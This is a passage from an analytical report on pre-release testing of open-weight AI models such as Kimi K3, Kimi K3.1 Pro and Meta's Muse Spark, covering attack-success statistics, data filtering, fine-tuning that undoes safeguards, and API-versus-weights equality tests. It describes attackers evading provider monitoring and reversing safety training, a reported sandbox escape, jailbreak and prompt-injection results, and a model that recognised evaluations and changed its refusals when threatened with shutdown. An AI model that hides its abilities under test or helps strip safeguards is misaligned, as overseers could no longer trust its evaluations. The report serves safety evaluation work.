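(1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 45 percent.

The result is therefore compatible with a model that almost never completes the attack or one that completes it nearly half the time. For a US model that succeeded in six of ten attempts, the same calculation gives a range of 26 to 88 percent, which overlaps with K3's. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of a difference between the two models because it includes partial progress from every attempt.

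If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the true success rate is 10 percent, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. At 45 percent, the attacker would need four, and at the bottom of the interval, roughly 900.

Twenty-two attempts would not cost much. At Moonshot's launch prices, they would cost about $1,600, or $71 each, assuming that each attempt uses all 100 million tokens, that 1 percent of these are output, and that the server has already stored 90 percent of the input from earlier requests, which makes it cheaper to process. If the server had stored none of the input, the total would be about $6,900. The $71 estimate is in line with UK AISI's figures for other models, which were about $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

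An attacker who uses Moonshot's API also gives the company a chance to notice and close the account. Running K3 privately avoids this but requires expensive hardware. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors. K3's custom licence also allows third parties to deploy the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An attacker could therefore rent access from a host that monitors its customers less closely than Moonshot does.

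The assumption that attempts are independent is harder to defend than the cost estimate, because repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. OpenAI's gpt-oss study corrects for this with a parameter, *α*. If *α* is 0.5, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts falls from 90 to 39 percent.

Real networks also differ. If K3 could always break into one network in ten and never into the other nine, repeated attempts on the same network would not help, but an attacker who tried 22 different companies would still have a 90 percent chance of getting into at least one. Trying many companies would suit a criminal who doesn't care which one pays a ransom, but it would be much less useful to someone with a particular target, who also risks alerting the defenders with each failure.

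The limit of 100 million tokens may have lowered the success rate as well. UK AISI reported in the summer of 2026 that letting agents use more computation changes their measured capability. An attacker who runs K3 privately can set a higher limit or none.

Testers can reduce this kind of uncertainty without the weights. If the institutes had run 100 attempts and seen ten successes, the confidence interval would have narrowed to 5 to 18 percent. Those attempts would have cost roughly $7,000 on the assumptions above. The institutes could also have tried a higher token limit and different agent software.

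### Tests after the weights came out

Once the weights were public, the institutes could have repeated their tests on a local copy and tried to fine-tune it. They updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but it still contains no test of the published weights. UK AISI had said it intended to test K3 after the release, but its list of publications as of 25 November 2026 shows no such test. UK AISI may have tested the model without publishing the results. By then Moonshot had announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the new model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

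The closest thing to a follow-up came from the security company Irregular, which ran its own copy of K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests, which cover short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

K3 did well on the short tasks. It also became the first open-weight model in Irregular's testing to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, the set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set. In the open-ended searches, K3 made progress but completed nothing that Irregular could verify. Irregular thinks the remaining gap between K3 and the best closed models has less to do with basic security knowledge than with working reliably over a long attack. If so, better agent software could help K3 more than extra training on security knowledge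 would.

These results broadly agree with the July assessment that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but behind the best closed models. They can't show whether the API score was too low, because Irregular used different tests and doesn't describe any fine-tuning. Another private firm, Frontier Security, reported that K3 had escaped a test environment developed by the UK institute, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, but this was not a repeat of the July assessment either.

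None of these accounts gives a score for a fine-tuned K3. People may have fine-tuned it, though its size would limit how many could afford to. Four months after the release, there is therefore still no public measurement of K3's elicitation gap in hacking.

### How far open models trail

This kind of test is better suited to estimating how far open-weight models trail closed ones, as UK AISI has done. For each open-weight model, the institute looks for an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counts the months between their releases. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task, and on simulated networks that included The Last Ones.

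On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. UK AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

For defenders, this means that when a closed model shows a new hacking ability, they have perhaps four to seven months to fix their systems before a model with similar ability is available without safeguards. They can use this estimate even if the tests missed part of what the open models can do. A moderate elicitation gap would shorten the time by some weeks or months, which makes the work more urgent but doesn't change what they should do. The same error matters more to a developer deciding whether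 to publish weights.

K3's results roughly match this estimate. A lag of four to seven months would put K3, released in July, level with closed models from December 2025 to March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026 with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever observed, so K3 would be expected to trail them.

If the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would reach the level of the April models between August and November 2026. UK AISI cautions that its estimate can't predict this, because it compares open-weight models with closed models released before the jump. Open-weight developers might take longer to repeat an unusually large advance, or they might catch up sooner, as they had been doing over the previous year. A full test of K3's weights would have given an early sign of which was happening.

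## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing cyber data before publishing the weights

Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its API first and as weights later, as it had done with K3. This time it also tried to make the weights less useful to hackers. It launched the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the weights came out on 4 November. It was already 5 November in China when the technology site IT之家 covered the release. For those 12 days, outsiders could test the model only through Moonshot's services.

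Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and both models have 2.8 trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro's licence allows anyone to modify and fine-tune it.

As a safeguard, Moonshot left hacking material out of that further training. Unlike an external filter, this kind of safeguard still applies to a downloaded copy, because the weights lack whatever the model would have learned from the missing material. Someone with the weights can still try to add that knowledge through more training.

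### What Moonshot removed

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily as the company scaled up the later training. Moonshot traced the rise to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security content scattered through the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training that uses more carefully selected text. It then removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

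The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express reports. It also argued that open models help organisations secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. These aims conflict to some extent, since defenders and attackers need much the same skill to find a flaw.

Moonshot also had legal and commercial reasons to show that it had reduced the model's hacking ability. A week before the launch, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent also reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model, and that Alibaba announced a new flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. If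 such rules depend on a model's score at release, a developer can comply by lowering that score, even if fine-tuning would raise it again.

### The with-and-without comparison

Moonshot's main evidence comes from an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. The model receives a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in a program such as the Linux kernel or Node.js, along with the program's source code and a compiled copy. It gets three attempts to write an attack that runs arbitrary code with the software's usual defences switched on. The version trained with the cyber data left in solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 percent.

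Few developers publish a comparison like this, and it is more informative than a single score for the finished model. Moonshot's filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase in score from further training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 scored 33.3 percent on the same test. Further training raised that score by 48 points with the data removed, and would have raised it by 57 points had the data been kept.

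The test also appears to be very small. The five scores in the table below are 81.0, 90.5, 33.3, 85.7 and 57.1 percent. A test with fewer than 150 tasks could produce all five only if the number of tasks is a multiple of 21. If there are 21 tasks, the models solved 17, 19, 7, 18 and 12. If there are 42, all five models would have had to solve an even number, which is possible but less likely.

The measured effect of the filtering is only two tasks out of 21. If two equally able models each had an 86 percent chance of solving any given task, the first would beat the second by two or more tasks about a quarter of the time, and the second would beat the first by that much equally often. The filtering probably reduced the model's ability, because practice usually helps, but this test is weak evidence of how much. K3.1 Pro's lead of ten tasks over K3 is much too large to be luck.

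### Scores beside other models

The table gives, as percentages, the cybersecurity scores that IT之家 published with the release of the weights and those that Maier and Constantin report for the unfiltered version and K3. ExploitBench is the public test of flaws in V8, and ExploitGym is another cybersecurity benchmark.

| Model | Weights | Internal exploit test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
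| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| K3.1 Pro without data removal | Unreleased | 90.5 | Not given | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 33.3 | Not given | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Open | 85.7 | Not given | Not given |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | Not given | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Not given | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Not given | 100 | 42.4 |

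These scores may not be directly comparable. According to Maier, Moonshot ran its model at maximum reasoning effort, mostly inside the agent software Claude Code, and took competitors' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs. The closed models ran "with fallback", so another model may have answered requests that their classifiers flagged. Fallback may have lowered the two Claude scores, but it can't have lowered Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

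K3.1 Pro's 74.7 percent on ExploitBench is also not directly comparable with the 32.2 percent that UK AISI and CAISI recorded for K3. The institutes used their own set-up, and the difference could come partly from the agent software or the limits on computation. In the table, only the internal test compares K3 with its successor.

Taken at face value, the table supports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro does not extend the absolute frontier, since all three closed models beat it on both public tests. The table can't support Moonshot's stronger claim that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. All three closed models came out in September 2026, less than three months before Moonshot released the weights.

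Other open-weight models are the better baseline for marginal risk, though, as they were for K3. K3.1 Pro beats GLM-5.3, the only open-weight rival with scores on the two public tests, by 20 points on ExploitBench and about 6 on ExploitGym. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is slightly ahead on the internal test, probably by a single task. So K3.1 Pro may well have extended what people can do with downloadable weights, even though it trails the frontier models Moonshot chose for comparison.

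### What the comparison leaves out

A tester with only API access to both versions could reproduce Moonshot's comparison by giving them the same tasks and counting each version's successes. The tester would conclude that the filtered version does worse. Using more tasks would make that conclusion more reliable, but would not show how well the filtered version does after someone has trained it on hacking material.

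In the earlier notation, Moonshot measured *s*, but the release decision depends on *C(W, b)*, the best score an attacker can reach. An attacker can train the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed, and plenty of it is public, including descriptions of old flaws, working exploits and practice challenges.

Moonshot's unfiltered version, whose training data included security material, scored 90.5 percent. A cautious developer could use that score as a rough estimate for the released weights after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned weights could score higher, because the unfiltered version picked up its skill as a by-product of broad coding data, whereas an attacker could train specifically for hacking.

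If a developer had set a danger threshold of 85 on this test, the released version would pass by scoring 4 points below it, but the unfiltered version would fail. Releasing the weights would then be justified only if fine-tuning could recover less than half of the 9.5 points that filtering removed. If the threshold were 95, both versions would pass and the filtering would hardly matter to the decision. Filtering changes the result only when the threshold lies between the two scores, and the decision then depends on how well the filtering survives fine-tuning. Maier's account of the launch post doesn't describe any test of whether it does.

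Moonshot had both a filtered and an unfiltered checkpoint, so an outsider with only API access would also have had to trust the company about which one the API was serving.

### Biology filtering that withstood fine-tuning

The best evidence that the effects of filtering can survive fine-tuning comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025). O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about such threats.

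The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. In the unlearning experiments, Che and colleagues could restore suppressed biology knowledge quickly because most of it was still in the weights, whereas a model that was never trained on the documents has to learn their contents from scratch.

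The attack was large in data but cheap in computation. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the whole run needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

A single H100 processor could do that in roughly nine hours at a realistic speed, for less than $20 at $2 an hour. OpenAI's gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with a budget of millions. Such an attacker may still lack the text, since 300 million tokens is around 2,000 long books on a narrow and dangerous subject. The result shows that filtering defeats an attacker with that much data, but not what someone with more could do.

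O'Brien and colleagues also found a way around the filtering that requires no training. The filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt contained it, and could do the same if a search tool retrieved it.

This second finding supports API-only evaluation, because a tester working through an interface can also paste in the relevant documents or connect the model to a search engine and measure how much of the lost performance returns. An interface test still can't measure how much of it would return with training.

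The first finding probably doesn't carry over to K3.1 Pro. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began, whereas Moonshot started from K3, which was already trained and able to hack. In the government institutes' test, K3 had completed one full attack on a simulated network. Filtering the data for later training stages could keep the model from improving on that, but it could not remove what K3 had already learned.

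### Viral sequences and the genome model Evo 2

The evidence from Evo 2, an open-weight model that reads and writes DNA sequences, is less encouraging. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, out of its training data to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests how well this worked on the version with 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the excluded kind of viral sequence and compared it with the original. They measured how well each version predicted unseen viral sequences and the effects of mutations, and how well virulence, the severity of the disease a virus causes, could be predicted from its internal signals.

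In some cases fine-tuning quickly recovered the excluded knowledge, and the model also got better at predicting sequences from viruses outside the training examples. The researchers also trained probes on the original model's internal signals and found information about viruses that the filtering was supposed to keep it from learning. A tester with only API access could not have read those signals and would have overestimated how well the filtering worked.

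One likely reason fine-tuning recovered more here than in *Deep Ignorance* is that viruses share much of their biology with the organisms they infect. They use the same genetic code and depend on host cells to make their proteins. Evo 2 learned these general patterns from the genomes its developers kept, so it had less left to learn from fine-tuning. Documents about biological threats also overlap with ordinary biology, but it may not be possible to infer the dangerous details from it. The two studies also measured different things, and predicting a sequence falls far short of making a working virus.

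*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses a design that would suit K3.1 Pro. It fine-tunes filtered protein models on viral data, compares them throughout with an unfiltered model of the same size, and calculates how much training computation it takes to undo the filter. That figure is more useful to a developer than a before-and-after score.

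The same researchers repeated one of their analyses without retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, so that one group of viruses would not dominate the result. Retroviruses had supplied 926 of the 1,461 sequences from viruses that infect humans. A hacking test needs a similar check, because filtering might work well for one kind of software flaw and fail for another, and an average would hide the difference.

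### Why hacking may be harder to filter out

Filtering is less promising for hacking than for biology. Some dangerous biology consists of particular facts, such as the effect of a specific change to a pathogen. Nobody can work these out from general knowledge alone, so removing the documents that contain them removes the knowledge. Writing an exploit depends much more on general skills, such as reading code, following how a program uses memory and working out why an attempt failed. Moonshot kept the coding tasks that teach those skills because K3.1 Pro would have been a much worse programmer without them.

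K3.1 Pro's scores fit this explanation. It scored more than twice as high as K3 on the internal test, even though Moonshot had removed the security material. Either the model learned most of what it needed from general coding practice, or the filters missed much of the security material. Both possibilities suggest that an attacker could restore what is missing with little effort.

An attacker can also grade the model's hacking attempts automatically. A computer can test whether an exploit runs the intended code and reward the model when it does, without an expert or an example answer. Many biology questions can only be checked in a laboratory. Reinforcement learning also works best when the model already succeeds sometimes, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' coding experiments, and K3.1 Pro solves most of Moonshot's hard tasks within three attempts.

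Reversing the filtering might not make K3.1 Pro much more dangerous, even if it is easy to do. Extra hacking practice added little to gpt-oss, and the same could be true of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's internal test can't settle this because the unfiltered version scored near the maximum. K3.1 Pro scored only 20.7 percent on ExploitGym, which leaves far more room for an improvement to show. Testing the unfiltered version on ExploitGym would have given better evidence of what the filtering achieved.

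The model's size is another obstacle for an attacker. IT之家 reports that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit precision, and ordinary fine-tuning needs several times as much memory as running a model. Methods such as LoRA reduce this considerably. Few individuals could still afford the hardware, but a well-funded group could, and it might share the result.

### Tests since the release

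With the published weights, outsiders could test the filtering by fine-tuning one copy of K3.1 Pro on security material and another on the same amount of ordinary code, then running both on ExploitBench. The second copy would show how much of any improvement came from more training alone. No one appears to have published such a test by late November 2026. Outsiders can't check Moonshot's own comparison, because the company has released neither the unfiltered version nor the internal test.

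Other outside tests covered different subjects. In Google's Android Bench, K3.1 Pro passed 24.0 percent of 30 long programming tasks, according to IT之家's *谷歌更新安卓 AI 开发基准榜单*. The security company Gray Swan tested how often malicious instructions in a prompt could change a model's behaviour, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives an attack success rate of 64.7 percent for K3.1 Pro. This rate matters to a business that uses the model as an agent, but it does not measure how well the model can hack.

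On 9 November, FAR.AI published a test of the model's refusals. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused almost every direct request for harmful help, but that these refusals were easy to bypass. If so, the remaining protection in a downloaded copy comes from whatever capability the model lost when Moonshot removed the data. For hacking, the only public measure of that loss is Moonshot's difference of 9.5 points.

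## Muse Spark: from a hosted Meta model to downloadable weights

Moonshot gave its retrained model a new version number when it published the weights. Meta has released several versions of Muse Spark, and the downloadable version differs from every version Meta had hosted before.

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta gave selected users a private API preview but kept the weights closed, unlike those of its earlier Llama models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. On 9 July, Meta opened version 1.1 to outside developers through an API. Mixpeek, a software company, dates version 1.2 to 5 August and version 1.3 to 2 September.

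On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, explains that the open version builds on the August release, with further safety training to make it harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". The open version shares a pretrained base model with version 1.3.

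Meta announced in August that the weights of version 1.2 would follow within weeks, according to the Adnkronos news report *Meta*. Outsiders had about ten weeks to study the hosted version, compared with 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Meta later changed the checkpoint they were studying.

### One risk threshold for hosted and open models

Meta's policy for severe risks, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI systems. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) states that the same standards apply to open, API and closed releases. Meta tests models before and after adding safeguards. A model reaches "high risk" if its capabilities could substantially contribute to any of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. Meta can then deploy it only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate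 or lower".

Meta applies the same threshold to every release but chooses its tests and safeguards to suit the way people will use the model. This was clearest in June, when it added Contemplating, a mode in which several agents work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) says the company did not test malicious fine-tuning because users had no access to the underlying model. Meta prioritized abilities that people could bring out through a chat window over those that need an API or the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of one of the framework's catastrophic outcomes in biology and chemistry until a later deployment required it.

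These choices were reasonable for a chat product, but none would be for downloadable weights. The same is true of an assumption in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which treated the API as a "conservative upper bound" on the added risk from all the products that used version 1.1. Meta's reason was that the API gave users the most freedom, but someone with the weights has even more.

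### Biological risk and the closed first version

In April Meta judged that Muse Spark had probably reached "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Muse Spark scored 49.7 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. GPT-5.4 scored about the same, at 49.5 percent. Meta could not rule out that a public release without safeguards would materially contribute to one of its catastrophic scenarios.

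As safeguards, Meta then made the assistant refuse dangerous requests, set up ways to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over time. Such detection and monitoring work only on a hosted model, so Meta could not have used the same argument to justify publishing the weights.

That doesn't prove that Meta kept the first version closed because of biological risk. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said at the launch that the company planned to open future versions, and The Decoder noted that Meta had to start recouping its heavy spending on AI. In October Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. By then Meta had a more advanced closed model, Muse Wonder.

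The case for an open release in April would have been stronger if Meta had judged Muse Spark by marginal risk, the risk it added beyond existing open models. Meta compared it with three unnamed open-weight models on what it calls bottlenecks, the difficult steps towards a weapon. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, against 53.3 for the best open model. On biological threats it scored 50.0 and an open model scored 56.3, and the best open model tied with it at 92.0 on carrying out the work. Anyone could already download a model that did about as well on two of the three measures. Meta's "high risk" judgement was about absolute risk, so this comparison did not change it.

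### How the open version passed

In July Meta kept its "high risk" judgement for version 1.1 in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity. Three months later it released the weights of a model built on a later version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the company's thresholds for release. Meta now called its policy the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and may have changed the policy's contents as well as its name.

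The only new safeguard Meta mentions in the announcement is the extra safety training. If that training is what reduced the risk, the case for release depends on how well it survives fine-tuning. Users could fine-tune Muse Spark Open from the day of its release, because Meta's training software, TorchTitan, already supported both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the model.

Meta doesn't say in the announcement whether it tried to undo the safety training before publishing the weights. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and still promises a full evaluation report "soon". That report could show whether Meta did adversarial fine-tuning, what data it used and how far the scores rose. OpenAI published at least some of that information for gpt-oss.

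The model could also have met the thresholds because Meta removed some dangerous knowledge, or decided that the model added little to what other open-weight models could already do. Meta claims only that Muse Spark Open is the most capable American open-weight model, so stronger Chinese ones may exist. Without Meta's reasoning, an outsider can't tell whether the release depended on weak capabilities, strong refusals or a comparison with rival models. Fine-tuning would weaken each of these arguments to a different extent.

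### Which findings carry over between versions

Meta tested versions 1.0 and 1.1 on many of the same measures, which gives some idea of how much can change between checkpoints three months apart. The scores below are percentages from the July report.

| Measure | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Laboratory protocol problems (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 88.0 |
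| Practical virology problems | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 65.4 | 92.9 |
| Software exploitation tasks (CyberGym) | 43.5 | 59.0 |
| Successful jailbreaks (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2 | 0.5 |
| Misaligned behaviour in staged agent tasks | 47.7 | 1.1 |

The biology scores hardly changed, so April's results predicted July's well. The cybersecurity scores rose enough to change Meta's risk judgement, so the April finding no longer held in July. This is probably because biology tests mostly measure knowledge from pretraining, while Meta's work on version 1.1 focused on coding and tool use. However, one pair of versions can't establish a general rule, and the first two biology scores had little room to rise.

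The same checkpoint can get different scores at different times. On a set of tasks that use biological design software, Meta gave version 1.0 a score of 46.2 in April and 39.2 in July, presumably because it had changed the test or how it ran the test. A tester who wants to compare a hosted version with the released weights should therefore rerun both in the same way.

Evidence of a dangerous ability carries over to Muse Spark Open better than evidence of safety does. Let *W* be the hosted version 1.2 and *W′* the open version. Suppose that the extra training taught the model to refuse without removing any ability, and that an attacker can undo it at a cost of *c*. Someone with a budget of *b* can then spend what is left on bringing out the original abilities, so

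*C(W′, b)* ≥ *C(W, b − c)*, approximately.

If *c* is small, a dangerous ability that a tester found in version 1.2 can probably still be recovered from the open weights. The unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues suggest that *c* is often small. This would not hold if Meta's training removed the ability more thoroughly than the unlearning methods in those experiments did.

A reassuring result is harder to transfer to the downloadable weights. Meta may have added an ability in version 1.2 that testers didn't find in version 1.1. And if the test included Meta's filters and monitoring, it measured a system that nobody can download. In April, Meta reported a 98.0 percent refusal rate on BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology requests, but that figure came from the deployed system, so it doesn't show how often the weights alone would refuse.

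For version 1.1, Meta made this easier to judge by testing up to three configurations: the deployed system with all its safeguards, the model without system-level safeguards, and a helpful-only version. The second is close to what someone gets by downloading the weights. Meta called it "unmitigated", although it still had its trained refusals.

Meta had less control when it tested other companies' models through their APIs. It reported no biology scores for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model refused too often. For the same reason, it compared Muse Spark with open-weight models in its social engineering tests. Outside testers of a hosted Muse Spark would face a similar obstacle unless Meta gave them one of the less protected configurations.

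Muse Spark Open's refusals need testing without any filters around the model, and its hacking ability needs testing with the tools an attacker would use. Both tests need repeating after fine-tuning, and none of the hosted results can replace those repeat tests. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes some outside help Meta had with hacking tests, but those tests covered only the first hosted version.

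Version 1.3 may show what else people could get the open weights to do, because the two share a base model. They differ in their later training, which someone with the weights can continue. An attacker doesn't have Meta's training data or budget, but could train the open model on answers from stronger hosted models, a method Kaunismaa and colleagues used in their experiments. If hosted version 1.3 crossed a danger threshold, that would be a reason to reassess Muse Spark Open, even though Meta could no longer withdraw it.

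### Llama 4 and the version on the leaderboard

Meta was open about having trained Muse Spark further before releasing it. Meta was much less clear in April 2025, when it entered a customized Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena but released a different version.

Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, writes that Meta fine-tuned particular models to do well on prominent benchmarks, reported their results and then released different models. He cites Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, who later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit".

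The customized Maverick made the public model look better than it was. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer who wanted permission to release a model would have the opposite incentive, to submit a weaker or more cautious version. The API score would then understate the released model's dangerous capabilities, even if the evaluator worked carefully.

Llama 4's weights were public, so anyone could run the ordinary version and see the difference. An evaluator using an API before release has no public weights to compare against. Once the weights are out, though, evaluators can check statistically whether the API had been serving them.

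### Comparing an API's answers with a set of weights

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat this as a two-sample problem. A tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a local copy of the weights, collects several answers from each, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. Single answers reveal little because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt can vary.

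Their method needs a measure of how similar two answers are. A simple one, *k*, counts the positions at which two strings match. If *y* and *y′* are answers from the API, and *z* and *z′* are answers from the local weights, the squared difference between the distributions is

*D*² = average *k(y, y′)* + average *k(z, z′)* − 2 × average *k(y, z)*.

This quantity is the squared maximum mean discrepancy. If the API and the weights produce answers from the same distribution, answers from different sources are as similar as those from the same source, and the expected value of *D*² is zero.

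For example, suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and *k* is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. The API answers "yes" 50 percent of the time, and the local weights answer "yes" 70 percent of the time. Two API answers match with probability 0.50, two local answers match with probability 0.58, and an API answer matches a local answer with probability 0.50. *D*² is therefore 0.50 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

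Chance produces some difference even when the models are identical. The tester can estimate how much by mixing the two sets of answers to each prompt, splitting them at random and recalculating *D*², and repeating this many times. If the original value is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the models differ. When the models are identical, this conclusion will be wrong about one time in 20.

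Gao and colleagues tried this on several kinds of distortion, such as storing the weights at lower precision, adding a watermark to the text, and fine-tuning. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught a distortion about three times in four (a median power of 77.4 percent). They then tested 31 commercial services that hosted four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the weights Meta had released.

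A test can find a difference even when the provider's model is no more or less dangerous. Lower precision, a hidden system prompt or a different sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) can change the distribution slightly without affecting capability much. The tester has to match those settings on the local copy. A test of Muse Spark 1.2 against the open weights would probably find a difference because of the additional safety training, which Meta had already disclosed. The tester would still need capability tests to find out what the difference means.

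A negative result also doesn't prove that the weights match. The test covers only the prompts the tester chose, and two checkpoints might answer those alike but differ on questions about pathogens. Small differences also take many samples to detect. If a provider sends a share *ε* of requests to another model, the squared difference is *ε*² times what it would be if all requests went to that model, so diverting one request in ten makes it a hundred times smaller.

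A dishonest provider could also recognise the test and send those prompts to the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined such strategies and found that text-only methods struggle to detect subtle or adaptive substitutions. Comparing log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible word, gives stronger evidence, but many APIs don't provide them.

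The main obstacle before a release is that outsiders don't have the weights. But they can save the API's answers and settings while the model is hosted, and compare those answers with the released model's as soon as the weights come out. This would have been a better check on Kimi K3 than the matching benchmark scores in Moonshot's two announcements. The comparison comes too late to prevent a release, but a developer who expects it has less reason to submit a different checkpoint.

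### A model that often recognised tests

Even if the tested and released weights are identical, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. According to Meta's April report, Apollo Research found that the first version of Muse Spark had the highest rate of this evaluation awareness it had observed in any model.

Meta investigated further and found signs that awareness of being tested had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. They were mostly external tests with publicly available materials, which may have made them easier to recognise. On Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned that it was being tested, and Meta did not find enough evidence to conclude that it was sandbagging.

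How often a model mentions that it is being evaluated is an incomplete measure of how well it can detect evaluations. Muse Spark mentioned this more often than any other model in Apollo's tests, but in a separate test that prompted models to identify evaluations, it scored 42.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4 percent. Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently strategic model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

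When Meta's researchers threatened to discontinue Contemplating during tests, it refused many more questions. An evaluator who counted refusals as wrong answers could have mistaken this for sandbagging. Meta found that the model's accuracy on the questions it did answer was about the same as before, and concluded from reading its reasoning that it was refusing out of concern for safety. An API can hide that reasoning from outside testers.

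With the weights, researchers could look for an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary use, weaken it, and run the test again. If the score stayed the same, awareness of being tested probably hadn't lowered it. If the score rose, they would need to check whether the change had only weakened refusals or disturbed the model in some other way. For example, they could make random changes of the same size and see whether the score also rose. They could also fine-tune the model on the subject of the test.

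These methods aren't certain to work, as the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues showed, but they give researchers evidence that is unavailable through an API. Researchers have been able to apply them to Muse Spark Open since October. But Apollo's finding was about the first hosted version, whose weights Meta has not released, so researchers have to measure evaluation awareness again in the open model before they can study its cause.

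## Government testing before release in the United States and the United Kingdom

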